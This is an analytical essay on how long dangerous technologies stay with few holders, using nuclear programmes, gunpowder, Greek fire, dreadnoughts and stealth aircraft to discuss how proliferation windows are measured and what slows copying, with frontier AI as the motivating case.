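# How Long Dangerous Technologies Stay in Few Hands, from Gunpowder to Frontier AI

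## What is a proliferation window, and how is one measured?

A proliferation window is the time between when one actor first gets a dangerous capability and when many others have it. The capability may be a weapon, such as a cannon or a nuclear bomb, or a method, such as a way to break a cipher. It may also be a frontier model, an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time.

The length of the window affects what governments can do. While a single state or company holds a capability, that holder alone decides how to use it, and a binding agreement needs few signatures. Once dozens of states and some armed groups hold it, an agreement needs many more, and everyone else also needs defences. People planning rules for AI therefore look to the history of weapons to gauge how much time they have.

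That history gives no single answer, even for one weapon. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years after 1945, yet more than sixty years passed before a tenth state had the bomb. Both figures are correct lengths of a window. They answer different questions, and a definition has to make room for both:

$$W(n) = t(n) - t(0)$$

$t(0)$ is the date when one actor first has a working version, whether or not anyone else knows, and $t(n)$ is the date when the $n$th further actor has one. The window $W(n)$ is $t(n) - t(0)$, so $W(1)$ is the first possessor's lead over the second and $W(9)$ is its lead over the tenth. The difficulty in measuring a window lies in choosing the dates.

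### A made-up weapon

Suppose State A has a working version of a new weapon in year 0 and tells nobody. Year 3 is the demonstration point, when A uses the weapon in a war and outsiders learn that it works. State B buys some from A in year 6, and State C builds its own in year 11. D and E buy in years 12 and 14, and in year 17 an armed group steals a few from a depot. F buys in year 19, G builds in year 20, H and I buy in years 23 and 27, and J, the tenth state, builds in year 30.

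| The window ends with | Years from first possession, any means of getting it | Years from demonstration, any means | Years from first possession, building only |
|---|---|---|---|
| the second state | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| the first non-state actor | 17 | 14 | not yet |
| the tenth state | 30 | 27 | not yet |

For the same thirty years of history, the proliferation window can be 3 years or 30, depending on how it is measured. If the window ends when ten states have the weapon, and only states that built it themselves count, it is still open, because only four states have ever built one.

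The starting point depends on whose time to prepare is being measured. Nobody outside State A could prepare a defence before the demonstration in year 3, so for outsiders the window starts then. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period from a capability's first demonstration to its wide availability the adaptation buffer. State A had three more years, which it could have used to build its own defences or plan how to guard the depot.

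Whether to count buyers as well as builders also depends on what the measure is for. A bought weapon can do as much harm as one the attacker built, so a measure of harm should include everyone who has the technology, whether they built, bought, stole or copied it. Counting only builders measures how long the know-how stayed with its first holders. That count is better for finding the bottleneck, the scarcest thing a follower needs, because buyers pay someone else to get past it.

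Measuring a window also requires deciding what counts as possession. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans counted a nuclear weapons project as complete at its first successful test or, if the state did not test, when it fielded operational weapons. He judged North Korea's 2006 test a failure and used 2009 instead, which added three years to that project. His later essay, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), dated Israel and Pakistan by weapons they had allegedly produced but not tested. Requiring a test would move Pakistan's date later, to its first test in 1998, and leave Israel without a date, because Israel has never carried out a confirmed test.

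### Unfinished cases and famous weapons

A second problem arises when a historian averages over several followers. In the example of the made-up weapon, C took 5 years to build it after deciding to try, G took 9 and J took 10, so the average is 8.

Three more states, K, L and M, never appeared in the timeline. K gave up after 12 years, L gave up after 15, and M is still trying after 21. They have no finishing dates, so the average leaves them out, although they found the job hardest. Together the six programmes have worked for 72 years (24 by the builders, 48 by the others) and produced three successes. If the chance of success is about the same in every year of every programme, the best estimate of the time needed is 72 divided by 3, or 24 years, which is three times the simple average.

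The assumption of a constant chance is crude, but the minimum average does not depend on it. If K, L and M had all succeeded at the moment the record stops, the average over the six programmes would be 72 divided by 6, or 12 years. If any of the three would have needed longer, the average would be higher.

The same problem arises when averaging across technologies. If rivals copied four weapons after 2, 4, 6 and 8 years, the average window is 5 years. Adding a fifth weapon, which its owner has kept to itself for 40 years so far, raises the average to at least 12.

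Nuclear weapons show how much this matters. Bleek, in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017), counted 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired deliverable weapons. A study of how long the bomb takes that covers only those ten leaves out most of the countries that considered building one. Hymans also counted 17 dedicated projects. On his dates, the ten successes took about ten and a half years on average. The other seven (six that ended without a bomb, and Iran's, which was unresolved when he counted) had run for a combined 107 years. Including those years gives roughly 21 years of effort per success.

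The correction also differs by period. All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, so it doesn't change their average. Only three of the ten that began later succeeded. Those three took about 17 years on average, but including the unfinished projects raises the figure to 53. That figure isn't a reliable forecast because it rests on only three successes. Still, averaging only the successful projects would have hidden most of the difference between the two periods.

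There is a good argument that this overcorrects, because the method treats every unfinished project as a serious attempt that fell short, and some were not. Levite (2019) argued that intelligence estimates, and many later studies, ascribed nuclear ambitions to states that had little or no desire for the bomb. Hymans removed Argentina from the list he started with because his own research had found that it never had a weapons project, and he added Yugoslavia, which the earlier list had classed as only exploring. A state may also stop for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as the fall of a government. Small decisions about what to count change the result a good deal. Libya's 33 years make up almost a third of the unfinished total, and leaving them out lowers the estimate from 21 years per success to 18.

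*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns that secrecy leaves the start and end dates of programmes uncertain, and that with so few successes, recoding a handful of cases can change a study's findings. It is therefore sensible to give both the simple average and the corrected one, and to say which projects account for the difference.

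The other main bias is in which weapons get into the sample. Weapons become famous because they won battles or frightened governments, which also makes other states want them. Few historians write about a device that one army tried and dropped. A sample of famous cases therefore over-represents weapons that other states were eager to copy, which tends to make windows look short. The nuclear bomb has the opposite effect, because it is famous partly for the effort to stop its spread. This bias can't be corrected arithmetically, as the one from unfinished projects can, because nobody keeps a register of all dangerous technologies from which to draw a fair sample.

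### The civilian baseline

Economists have measured the spread of ordinary technologies on a much larger scale. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies, ranging from steamships and railways to cellphones and MRI scanners, in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted these technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. Economists call this interval the adoption lag.

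They did not observe these lags directly, since for most countries there is no good record of the day the first telephone arrived. They inferred them from the shape of the growth in use. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, in which the average was still 47 years, sets out the method. For each country and technology they took a yearly measure of use, such as the tonnage of steamships. In their model a newly arrived technology grows quickly at first, because each new version adds a lot to a small stock, and then more slowly as versions accumulate. Without its terms for national income, the equation is

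$$m = a + bt + c\,\ln(t - v - D)$$

where $m$ is the logarithm of use in year $t$, $v$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag. The constant $a$ differs between countries. Comin and Hobijn estimated $b$ and $c$ from American data and applied them everywhere. The logarithm climbs steeply just after adoption and flattens later, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For steamships, which they date from an American patent of 1788, the method gives adoption in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

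The method often fails. Of 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data, the study kept 836. Most of the rejected estimates implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention. The median lag among the remaining pairs was 35 years, well below the mean, because a minority of very late adopters pulls the mean up.

Three economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, have since extended the work. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) covers 31 technologies and 139 countries, adding mobile networks, solar and wind power and electric cars, and finds an average lag of 41 years. It too had to discard many pairs, keeping 1,275 of 2,233. It includes only major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so inventions that never spread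 are missing, as they are from the history of weapons.

| Technology (year of invention) | Average lag in years | The fastest tenth of countries had it within |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships (1788) | 119 | 32 |
| Telephone (1876) | 51 | 1 |
| Cars (1885) | 39 | 12 |
| Personal computers (1973) | 14 | 11 |
| Electric cars (1973) | 37 | 36 |
| 3G mobile networks (2001) | 7 | 2 |

*Estimates from Fink and colleagues.*

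Newer technologies have generally spread faster. In Comin and Hobijn's draft, an invention that came ten years later took 4.3 fewer years to reach countries, on average. The unfinished-case problem could explain part of that. A country that still lacks a technology has no curve to fit, so it contributes no lag, and data that end in 2023 can't show a lag above 14 years for a network launched in 2009. But the draft finds almost the same trend before and after 1950, and the cut-off matters much less for the older inventions, so most of the speed-up looks real. The electric car is an exception, and it shows how much a lag depends on the chosen start date. Fink and colleagues date it from a General Motors prototype of 1973. Their average lag of 37 years therefore ends in 2010, the first year of their data on electric cars.

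An adoption lag is an average over every country with usable data, including those with little money for the technology or little reason to want it. A weapons window is the lag of one early follower, with $W(1)$ for the fastest and $W(9)$ for the ninth fastest. Comparing a weapons window with average lags of 41 or 45 years therefore can't establish that weapons spread unusually fast. The right-hand column of the table is closer to what a weapons window measures, and its values can be much shorter than the average. Cars took 39 years on average, but a tenth of the countries had them within 12.

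The fast followers also tend to be the same countries each time. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) examined about 115 technologies and found that countries' rankings by level of adoption hardly change from one technology to the next. A rival that wants a new weapon badly enough to build it is probably near the top of that ranking. Motives differ between weapons and civilian technologies, however. The maker of a telephone wants to sell it abroad, while the holder of a new weapon may forbid its sale, and a frightened rival will pay far more for a weapon than any customer would for a telephone. Secrecy lengthens the window and fear shortens it, so the civilian figures cannot serve even as an upper or lower limit.

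The date a technology arrives is also a limited measure of what a country can do with it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri Ferrer, 2013) separates the date of arrival from the depth of later use. Indonesia trailed Britain by 131 years in steam and motor ships, while Vietnam trailed the United States by only 11 in personal computers. Yet, relative to income, Vietnam was further behind the United States in its use of computers than Indonesia was behind Britain in its use of ships. The same distinction applies to weapons, since $W(n)$ counts both a state with one missile and a state with a thousand as possessors.

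ChatGPT is the fastest case of diffusion in the civilian record. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the opening chapter of its 2026 report on innovation, reports that it had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. Those people could use the system, but its maker, OpenAI, kept the model on its own servers and could cut any of them off. By the definition above, the technology still had no further possessors after those few days.

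## How long did gunpowder weapons take to spread?

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal. Chinese alchemists discovered it by the ninth century while looking for a drug to prolong life, and by 919 Chinese soldiers were using it to light a flamethrower. Guns followed about three centuries later. Europeans first wrote about the powder in the 1260s and had guns by 1326, so the powder took roughly four centuries to appear in European writing, while guns reached Europe within about a century.

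### The two lags

The first printed formulas for gunpowder appeared in a Chinese military encyclopaedia of 1044. The English friar Roger Bacon described the mixture 223 years later, in 1267.

The oldest gun with an undisputed date is from 1298 and comes from the ruins of Xanadu, the summer palace of the Mongol emperors of China. Florence ordered metal cannon in 1326. The earliest known European picture of a gun is in a manuscript that Walter de Milemete made for Edward III of England, which the University of Oxford's *Firearms* dates to 1326–27. Going by these dates, guns took 28 years to spread from China to Europe.

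Both figures are uncertain, because an old gun or document proves only that the weapon existed by that date. *A look at the invention and innovations of gunpowder weapons in China* (Andrade, 2022) points out that the Xanadu gun carries a serial number, so workshops were probably already making guns routinely. A bronze gun found in a cellar in Gansu, in north-western China, may date from between 1214 and 1227. *The Mongol Empire* (Haw, 2013) argues from Chinese texts that true guns quite probably existed by 1200.

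The start date also depends on what counts as a gun. Guns developed from the fire lance, a tube on a pole that shot out flames and, in later versions, scraps of metal or pottery. In a true gun, the ball fits the barrel closely enough that little gas escapes around it. The Gansu gun had a nine-centimetre ball in a twelve-centimetre barrel, so it may not qualify. A researcher quoted in Archaeology's *Fire Lances and Cannons* thinks even the Xanadu gun may have been closer to a fire lance. *The guns of Kaifêng-Fu* (1979), a lecture by the historian of Chinese science Joseph Needham, puts the first true gun at about 1290.

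The European date is firmer. In 1321, a well-travelled Venetian listed the weapons needed for a new crusade and left out gunpowder weapons, so guns had probably not been in Europe for long by 1326.

| What spread, and where the count starts | East Asia | Europe | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powder, from its first known military use | 919 | 1267 | 348 |
| Powder, from the first printed formulas | 1044 | 1267 | 223 |
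| Powder, from the first mixtures that could break walls | about 1230 | 1267 | about 37 |
| Gun, on Haw's estimate | by 1200 | 1326 | 126 or more |
| Gun, from the Gansu find | 1214–1227 | 1326 | 99–112 |
| Gun, on Needham's estimate | about 1290 | 1326 | about 36 |
| Gun, from the Xanadu find | 1298 | 1326 | 28 |

The gun's lag was therefore probably longer than 28 years. Even counted from 1200, though, it would be only a little more than half of gunpowder's 223 years.

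### Why the gun's lag was shorter

Saltpetre was the bottleneck in making gunpowder. Chinese workers spent about seven centuries improving how they collected and purified it before anyone in the Islamic world or Europe knew about it. Needham thought that by the end they were producing it on a manufacturing scale, yet could not tell scholars exactly how they did it. Such tacit knowledge, which documents do not convey, may explain why a formula could be in print for two centuries without anyone in Europe using it. Arab writers first mentioned saltpetre in the early thirteenth century, and called it "Chinese snow". By the time guns existed, people in the Arab world and Europe already knew about gunpowder. They still needed a metal tube strong enough to contain the explosion, and both regions had skilled metalworkers.

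The powder of 1044 was also a poor weapon because it burned fiercely but did not explode with much force. Needham dated the first really destructive explosions, which could break city gates and blow up walls, to about 1230. Counting from then, the powder took about 37 years to reach Europe, almost the same as his figure for the gun. Both dates are rough, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that much of the 223 years passed before the powder was worth copying.

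Travel had also changed by the 1250s. The Mongol empire stretched from Korea to Russia, and European friars and merchants were crossing it, a journey nobody had made routinely in 1044.

China's nearby rivals got gunpowder weapons much sooner than Europe did. In 1126 the defenders of Kaifeng, the capital of China's Song dynasty, used gunpowder bombs against an army of the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria. The Jurchen withdrew, and when they returned the next year they had gunpowder bombs too, according to Andrade, though they may already have known something about gunpowder before the siege. Europeans would not hear of it for more than a century.

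### How the knowledge reached Europe

Needham doubted that the Mongol armies that invaded Poland and Hungary in 1241 brought guns to Europe, because they fought as mounted archers and no firearm of the time was any use on horseback. He thought individual travellers were more likely to have done so. Franciscan friars visited the Mongol court in the 1250s. Rabban Bar Sauma, a Christian priest from Beijing, reached Rome in 1287 and went on to Bordeaux. European merchants had a settlement in Hangzhou. Needham imagined that a Chinese gunner had come west with one of these parties, but admitted that no record of such a man exists. Andrade gives the Mongols a larger role and thinks that guns probably reached Europe by several routes, some of them by sea.

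Chinese officials may have tried to keep knowledge of gunpowder within China. Needham found a copy of the 1044 encyclopaedia in Beijing with its whole gunpowder chapter missing, and took this to mean that the information was still restricted when the copy was made. But one incomplete book is weak evidence, and this edition dates from the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368, by which time Europeans already had guns.

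Some historians suspect that Europeans invented the gun independently. Their best evidence is that no reliable record mentions guns in the Middle East before the 1360s or in Russia before 1382, although both are nearer to China than England is. If guns had travelled west overland, they should have left earlier traces along the way. *Firearms* (Chase 2003) finds that the Arabs, Turks, Iranians and Indians all obtained firearms directly or indirectly from Europeans.

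Against this, Needham noted that the first European guns had an odd vase shape, and that Chinese drawings show guns of exactly the same shape. But the Chinese manual with the most information on these weapons survives in several versions, which Needham dated between 1280 and 1380. A drawing in it could therefore be later than Milemete's, which weakens the argument. Needham conceded that he could not be completely certain that China had this type of gun first.

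The pace of development is better evidence that Europe learned of guns from China. In China, about 370 years passed between the first military use of gunpowder and Needham's first true gun, with many forms of fire lance in between. In Europe, about 60 years passed between Bacon's description of gunpowder and the cannon of 1326, and no such series of earlier weapons is known. Europeans either worked about six times as fast or had heard that a tube full of powder could throw a ball. Chase reports that historians now generally accept a Chinese origin, but the surviving evidence can't show whether a gun, a gunner or only a rumour reached Europe. The window is the same length in each case, but the explanation for it differs because a rumour is much easier to carry than a gun.

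Europeans had guns long before they used them in large numbers. By Andrade's figures, gunners made up 10 per cent of Ming infantry by 1380 and about 30 per cent by 1466. European infantry did not reach 30 per cent until the mid-1500s, more than two centuries after the first European record of guns in 1326. Europeans put their effort into siege cannon instead, probably because European stone walls were only 1.5 to 3 metres thick, while a typical Chinese city wall was 10 to 20 metres thick at the base. By the early 1500s European guns were better than Chinese ones.

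### Japan after 1543

Koreans adopted guns from China in the 1300s, but nearby Japan did not take them up until two centuries later. Japanese soldiers had faced Mongol gunpowder bombs in 1274, and a Korean envoy obtained a Chinese-made cannon from Japanese pirates in 1418, but neither event led to wide use of gunpowder weapons in Japan.

In 1543 (Chase says 1542) a Chinese ship carrying Portuguese traders landed on the island of Tanegashima. The island's fifteen-year-old lord bought two matchlocks, long guns that fire when a slow-burning cord touches the powder, and had his smiths copy them. According to a chronicle his family commissioned about sixty years later, the smith could make the barrel but, even with two working guns to study, could not close its rear end securely until the next year, when another foreign ship brought a smith who showed him how. The family had reason to embellish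 the story, but this detail is believable because closing the barrel required a screw thread, which Japanese smiths of the time did not normally make.

After that, production spread quickly. According to one report, Japanese smiths made more than 300,000 guns within ten years, which is hard to believe. That would be more than 30,000 a year, while the Ming government's Bureau of Armaments, one of several bodies supplying a far larger army, had a quota of 3,000 hand-held guns every three years. But production did grow. In 1575, 32 years after the first two guns came ashore, the warlord Oda Nobunaga fielded large numbers of gunners at the battle of Nagashino.

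A sample and skilled smiths can't be the whole explanation, since Japan had skilled smiths in 1418 too. The Portuguese guns were also better than the earlier Chinese ones, and when the Portuguese arrived, Japan's warlords were fighting one another for control of the country. After that fighting ended in the early 1600s, the Japanese largely neglected guns.

Chase builds a wider explanation around demand. Early guns were ineffective against the mounted nomads of the steppe and desert. Guns developed fastest in western Europe and Japan, the only technologically advanced regions that did not have to fight these nomads. Andrade's count of Ming gunners is a problem for a simple version of this argument, since an army that was nearly a third gunners had not neglected guns. The argument works better for the period after 1500, when the Chinese found foreign guns far superior to their own.

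Making guns also required chemistry and metallurgy, which Chase finds only in Europe, the Middle East, India and East Asia. Some peoples in Africa and the Americas learned to use firearms well but had to get the guns and powder from outside. They had guns early but could not make their own for centuries, so how long the weapons took to reach them depends on whether buyers count.

### Greek fire

Greek fire was a burning liquid that the Byzantine Empire, the surviving eastern half of the Roman Empire, sprayed at enemy ships from the 670s. The Byzantines credited it to Callinicus, a refugee from Syria. They kept the recipe secret and eventually lost it. Most modern scholars think it was petroleum mixed with resin.

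The Byzantines' rivals had something similar. Arab armies used naphtha, a light petroleum, freely in their wars, and Needham notes that by the tenth century Chinese rulers were giving it to one another as presents. The Chinese flamethrower of 919 pumped out the same kind of fuel. If the capability is throwing burning petroleum at an enemy, China had it within about 250 years of Callinicus, but nobody else ever had the Byzantine recipe. Enemies with a workable substitute also had less reason to buy the recipe or spy on its makers.

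The Byzantines guarded Greek fire carefully. In the tenth century the emperor Constantine VII advised his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for it, and to say that an angel had revealed it to the first Christian emperor on condition that only Christians in the capital make it. In 812 a Bulgarian army captured a Byzantine town and took 36 of the bronze tubes used to spray it, along with a large supply of the liquid. No record shows that the Bulgarians ever used them. They had more samples than the lord of Tanegashima, but apparently nobody to teach them how to prepare the fuel and work the pumps.

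Limiting a method to a few people makes it harder to steal, but also easier to lose when they die or the state stops paying them. The Byzantines probably lost Greek fire this way, although no source describes how it disappeared.

### What a modern reader can take from these cases

The number of years is the least useful part of the gunpowder case. Needham dates Bar Sauma's travels across Asia and Europe to 1278–90, and those twelve years are a large share of a lag of 28 or 36 years. Modern followers don't have that delay. The dates are also too imprecise to compare with a modern window of a few years, since the date of the first gun alone is uncertain by about a century.

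The bottlenecks are a better guide, because some of them had little to do with distance. Workers learned to purify saltpetre and close gun barrels from other workers, so a faster ship would only have brought a teacher sooner. Demand also mattered. Japan had access to guns for more than a century before its warlords wanted them in large numbers.

These cases also can't show how often secrecy works, because the bias towards famous weapons favours secrets that were kept. Greek fire is remembered because its secret held, and few chroniclers would have bothered to describe a secret that leaked within a year.

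## Why were some industrial weapons copied within three years and others only after decades?

By the early twentieth century every great power had steelworks, shipyards and chemical plants, and news of a weapon crossed Europe in days, so the slow journeys that had delayed the spread of gunpowder no longer mattered. Britain and Germany each matched one of the other's new weapons in under three years. Yet China put its first stealth aircraft into service 34 years after the United States did, even though Chinese hackers had copied American blueprints in the meantime.

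### Poison gas and the Dreadnought

Germany released chlorine gas near the Belgian town of Ypres on 22 April 1915, and Britain did the same at Loos, in northern France, five months later, on 25 September. Chlorine was already an ordinary industrial product, so the British could copy the weapon without a new discovery or outside help. They had to find enough chlorine and train men to release it. Using it well took longer, and at Loos the wind carried some of the gas back over the British lines.

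A battleship was much harder to copy. HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns where most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines made it faster than any of them. Germany's first equivalent, the Nassau, entered service in October 1909, two years and ten months later. The idea was not secret, since American and Japanese designers had been planning similar ships before Dreadnought was finished. Germany also had a strong reason to hurry. Sandhaus points out in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that the new ship made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's, so Britain lost its existing lead.

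Germany managed this despite its own navy's policy. According to Gilli and Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that more expensive ships would lose him support at home. Although the navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, German yards kept drawing up obsolete designs until late 1905. Tirpitz also obstructed German research on turbines. Germany's steel and chemical industries made up for these delays. The steelmaker Krupp could roll six-inch armour about as strong as Britain's eight-inch plate, and German chemists produced better propellant. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets had almost the same hit rate, 2.45 per cent for the British and 2.3 per cent for the Germans.

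The three-year figure generously counts Nassau as Dreadnought's equivalent, even though Nassau still had piston engines. Germany's first battleship with turbines, the Kaiser, entered service in 1912, nearly six years after Dreadnought. Matching the design also didn't win Germany the naval race, because Britain could still pay for more ships. Britain entered the war with 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction against Germany's 26, according to the International Encyclopedia of the First World War's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015).

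### How long stealth lasted

A stealth aircraft reflects so little of a radar's signal that the radar detects it only at short range. In the early 1970s most designers thought this was not worth attempting, because of a rule about radar:

$$R \propto \sigma^{1/4}$$

$R$ is the distance at which a radar detects the aircraft, and $\sigma$ is its radar cross section, a measure of how much signal it reflects back. Halving the cross section shortens the detection distance by only about a sixth. Shortening it by nine-tenths requires a cross section 10,000 times smaller.

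In 1974 engineers at the American company Lockheed began to find shapes that could achieve reductions on that scale. Part of the theory came from the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev, who published his work in 1962. American intelligence translated it in 1971. The Soviet government had the theory first but did not use it. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis by a US Air Force officer, finds that the Soviet Union had the industry to build stealth aircraft but chose to spend on air defences.

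The first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, entered service in October 1983. The American government kept it secret until November 1988, then used it over Panama in 1989 and, far more visibly, over Iraq in 1991. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, and Russia's, the Su-57, entered service at the end of 2020.

| The window starts when | Years to China's J-20 | Years to Russia's Su-57 |
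|---|---|---|
| the F-117 enters service in secret (1983) | 34 | 37 |
| the American government reveals it (1988) | 29 | 32 |
| it leads the air attack on Iraq (1991) | 26 | 29 |
| the F-22, a more advanced fighter, enters service (2005) | 12 | 15 |

The first and last rows measure different achievements. Nobody copied the F-117. China and Russia instead tried to match the F-22, which combines stealth with sustained supersonic flight and software that merges data from its sensors.

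About fifteen of the 34 years passed before China began work on the J-20 in the late 1990s. The project then took about twenty years, roughly as long as the F-22 took the Americans. Russia's project began in 2002 and took eighteen years.

Secrecy helps explain the wait. Alan Brown, one of the F-117's designers, said that secrecy was meant partly to hide that anyone had solved the problem of stealth, because no rival would spend money on a problem it thought insoluble. The collapse of the Soviet Union then removed the most capable rival for a decade. Neither secrecy nor the Soviet collapse explains why China, once it had begun, saved so little time by knowing that stealth worked.

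These figures count only countries that built the weapons themselves. The United States has also sold a later stealth fighter, the F-35, to its allies, and about ten of them now fly it. Buying the plane let them bypass the bottleneck, but the US government decided which allies could buy it.

### Gilli and Gilli's argument

Andrea and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, think the twenty years reflect the growing complexity of weapons. They argue that this complexity has removed most of the advantage a latecomer once had from copying what works and skipping the failures. Political scientists had generally assumed that latecomers still had this advantage, and many added that globalisation and computer hacking had made copying easier still.

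Their evidence begins with the number of parts in a combat aircraft, which rose from hundreds in the 1930s to tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Parts can interfere with each other, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of parts, so 300 parts make about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 make about 45 billion. Most of those pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has also grown, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22.

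The more complex a weapon is, the more absorptive capacity a follower needs to copy it. Economists use this term for the laboratories, machines, test sites and experienced staff without which a stolen design is useless. Before 1914 a country could borrow much of this from civilian industry. The skills for making sewing machines and bicycles carried over to cars, and during the First World War the car maker Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Modern military engines need machine tools more precise than any civilian firm uses. When a spy ring gave the Soviet Union the secret of America's quiet submarine propellers, Soviet machines could not cut metal accurately enough to make them. The Soviet Union solved that part of the problem in the 1980s by buying suitable machines from a Japanese firm, in breach of Western export controls.

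The know-how has also become harder to write down or pass on. On Tanegashima in the 1540s, one visiting smith could supply what the Japanese copy of a gun lacked. Fifty engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector from that project would know only a small part of what it took. Blueprints also can't cover every small detail that matters. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil a stealth aircraft's radar signature. Even the original maker can lose the know-how, as the United States found in the 1990s when it could not reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads because the records were thin and most of the experts had left. Recovering it took ten years and more than $90 million.

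### Do the two cases prove it?

The Gillis compare Germany's copying of Dreadnought with China's attempt to copy the F-22 because on the usual theory China should have had the advantage. China's economy grew by 3,092 per cent between 1991 and 2017, against Germany's 88 per cent between 1890 and 1916, and its military budget grew about tenfold while Germany's doubled. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including stealth fighter designs. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and had Russian experts to train its workers.

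Even so, Germany needed three to five years and China about twenty, and the Gillis judged the J-20 inferior to the F-22 when it arrived. The J-20's shape made it easier to detect from the side and rear, and the engine meant for it had exploded in a ground test in 2015. China had trouble even with older aircraft. At one point the engines for its copy of Russia's Su-27 reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original.

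Two cases from Japan support the same conclusion. In 1905 its navy mostly sailed British-built warships, and by the 1920s its own dockyards could match any navy's. By the 1990s Japan was a leader in electronics and had worked with American arms makers for decades, but the fighter it built then, based on the American F-16, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

The evidence that imitation has become harder relative to invention is weaker. Britain designed and built Dreadnought in about two years, and Germany took longer than that to match it. China took about as long over the J-20 as the Americans did over the F-22. On those dates, the follower was not faster than the leader in either case, but the time anyone needs to build a leading weapon grew. The long window could therefore exist because twenty-year projects have replaced two-year ones, even if imitators have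 not lost a special advantage. The Gillis could fairly reply that China should have been faster with so much stolen data, but that wouldn't show that Germany had a shortcut.

They also hold the two followers to different standards. They count Germany as having caught up within three to five years, although its first dreadnoughts lacked turbines, but treat the J-20 as a partial failure because its engines were weak. Germany was still faster if the same standard is applied to both. Building the first ship or aircraft of the kind took Germany about three years and China about twelve, and matching the engine took Germany about six years and China more than twelve.

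They make a minor error in comparing the prices of the J-20 and the F-22. They put the J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and the F-22 at $143 million, and call this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent. Those prices give a saving of 16 to 30 per cent, although neither price is certain and both leave out development costs.

### The replies, and China since 2025

In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, the Gillis discussed the objection they heard most often, that a state with enough political will finds a way. Mauro Gilli answered that China had wanted a good fighter engine since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on engines in a decade without getting one. Andrea Gilli said that the criticism came mostly from political scientists, while engineers and officers largely agreed with him and Mauro. The engineers' agreement is some evidence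 that the work is hard, but weaker evidence of how long a rich state will keep paying for it.

Gady raised a different objection, that a follower need not copy at all. An anti-ship missile costs at most a little over a million dollars, while the newest American aircraft carrier costs more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli accepted the point but noted that China was also building carriers and fighters, which it would be unlikely to do if it thought missiles were enough. The Gillis and two critics continued the argument in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2019), in the journal that had published the article. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union had never been able to do.

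Events since then support the critics on quantity but leave quality unsettled. Balestrieri (2026), in *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*, compares that estimate with the 187 F-22s the Americans built. An air force is unlikely to buy 500 aircraft with an unreliable engine, so China has probably solved at least part of the engine problem that looked hopeless in 2018. Its carrier Fujian also launched a second type of stealth fighter, the J-35, during sea trials, making China the second country with a stealth fighter that flies from ships. Balestrieri still ranks Chinese pilots behind American ones, and China last fought a war in 1979.

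The next generation of fighters is a harder test of the Gillis' argument. In late December 2024, photographs appeared of two new tailless Chinese designs, which the Lowy Institute (2025) treats as evidence of two separate programmes to succeed aircraft like the F-35. In March 2025, after secret test aircraft had flown, the United States picked Boeing to build its own next-generation fighter, the F-47. Neither country has such a fighter in service. The larger Chinese design was still changing between test flights in September 2026 (Trevithick 2026, *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights*). Frank Kendall, who ran the US Air Force until January 2025, said that American technology is generally more sophisticated, and that the Chinese aircraft "may not be quite as good as us, but I don't know" (Altman 2026, *How China's Stealth Technology Stacks Up*).

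This is roughly what one should expect if tacit knowledge comes from experience. A country that has spent twenty years on its first stealth fighter has engineers, test ranges and suppliers for the second. The Gillis wrote that China was not destined to fail but couldn't skip the apprenticeship. Their argument therefore implies that a country will take a long time to copy its first advanced weapon and less time to copy later ones, which is less comfortable for Washington than the conclusion most readers drew from the article in 2019.

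### Aircraft carriers and the cost of reorganising

The Gillis argue against a view they attribute to the political scientist Michael Horowitz, that copying a particular piece of military hardware is not difficult. Horowitz's own explanation of slow spread, the adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), is that two factors determine who adopts a new way of fighting. Financial intensity is the money required, which is lower when civilian industry already makes similar things. Organisational capital is a military's ability to change how it works. Horowitz judges this partly by how much the military spends on experimentation, how broadly it defines its job and how long it has gone without an upheaval.

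If a weapon is expensive but needs little reorganisation, rich states adopt it and keep their lead. Horowitz puts nuclear weapons in this group because a state can run them outside its ordinary military structure. Small newcomers can overtake old powers when a method is cheap but requires a new kind of organisation.

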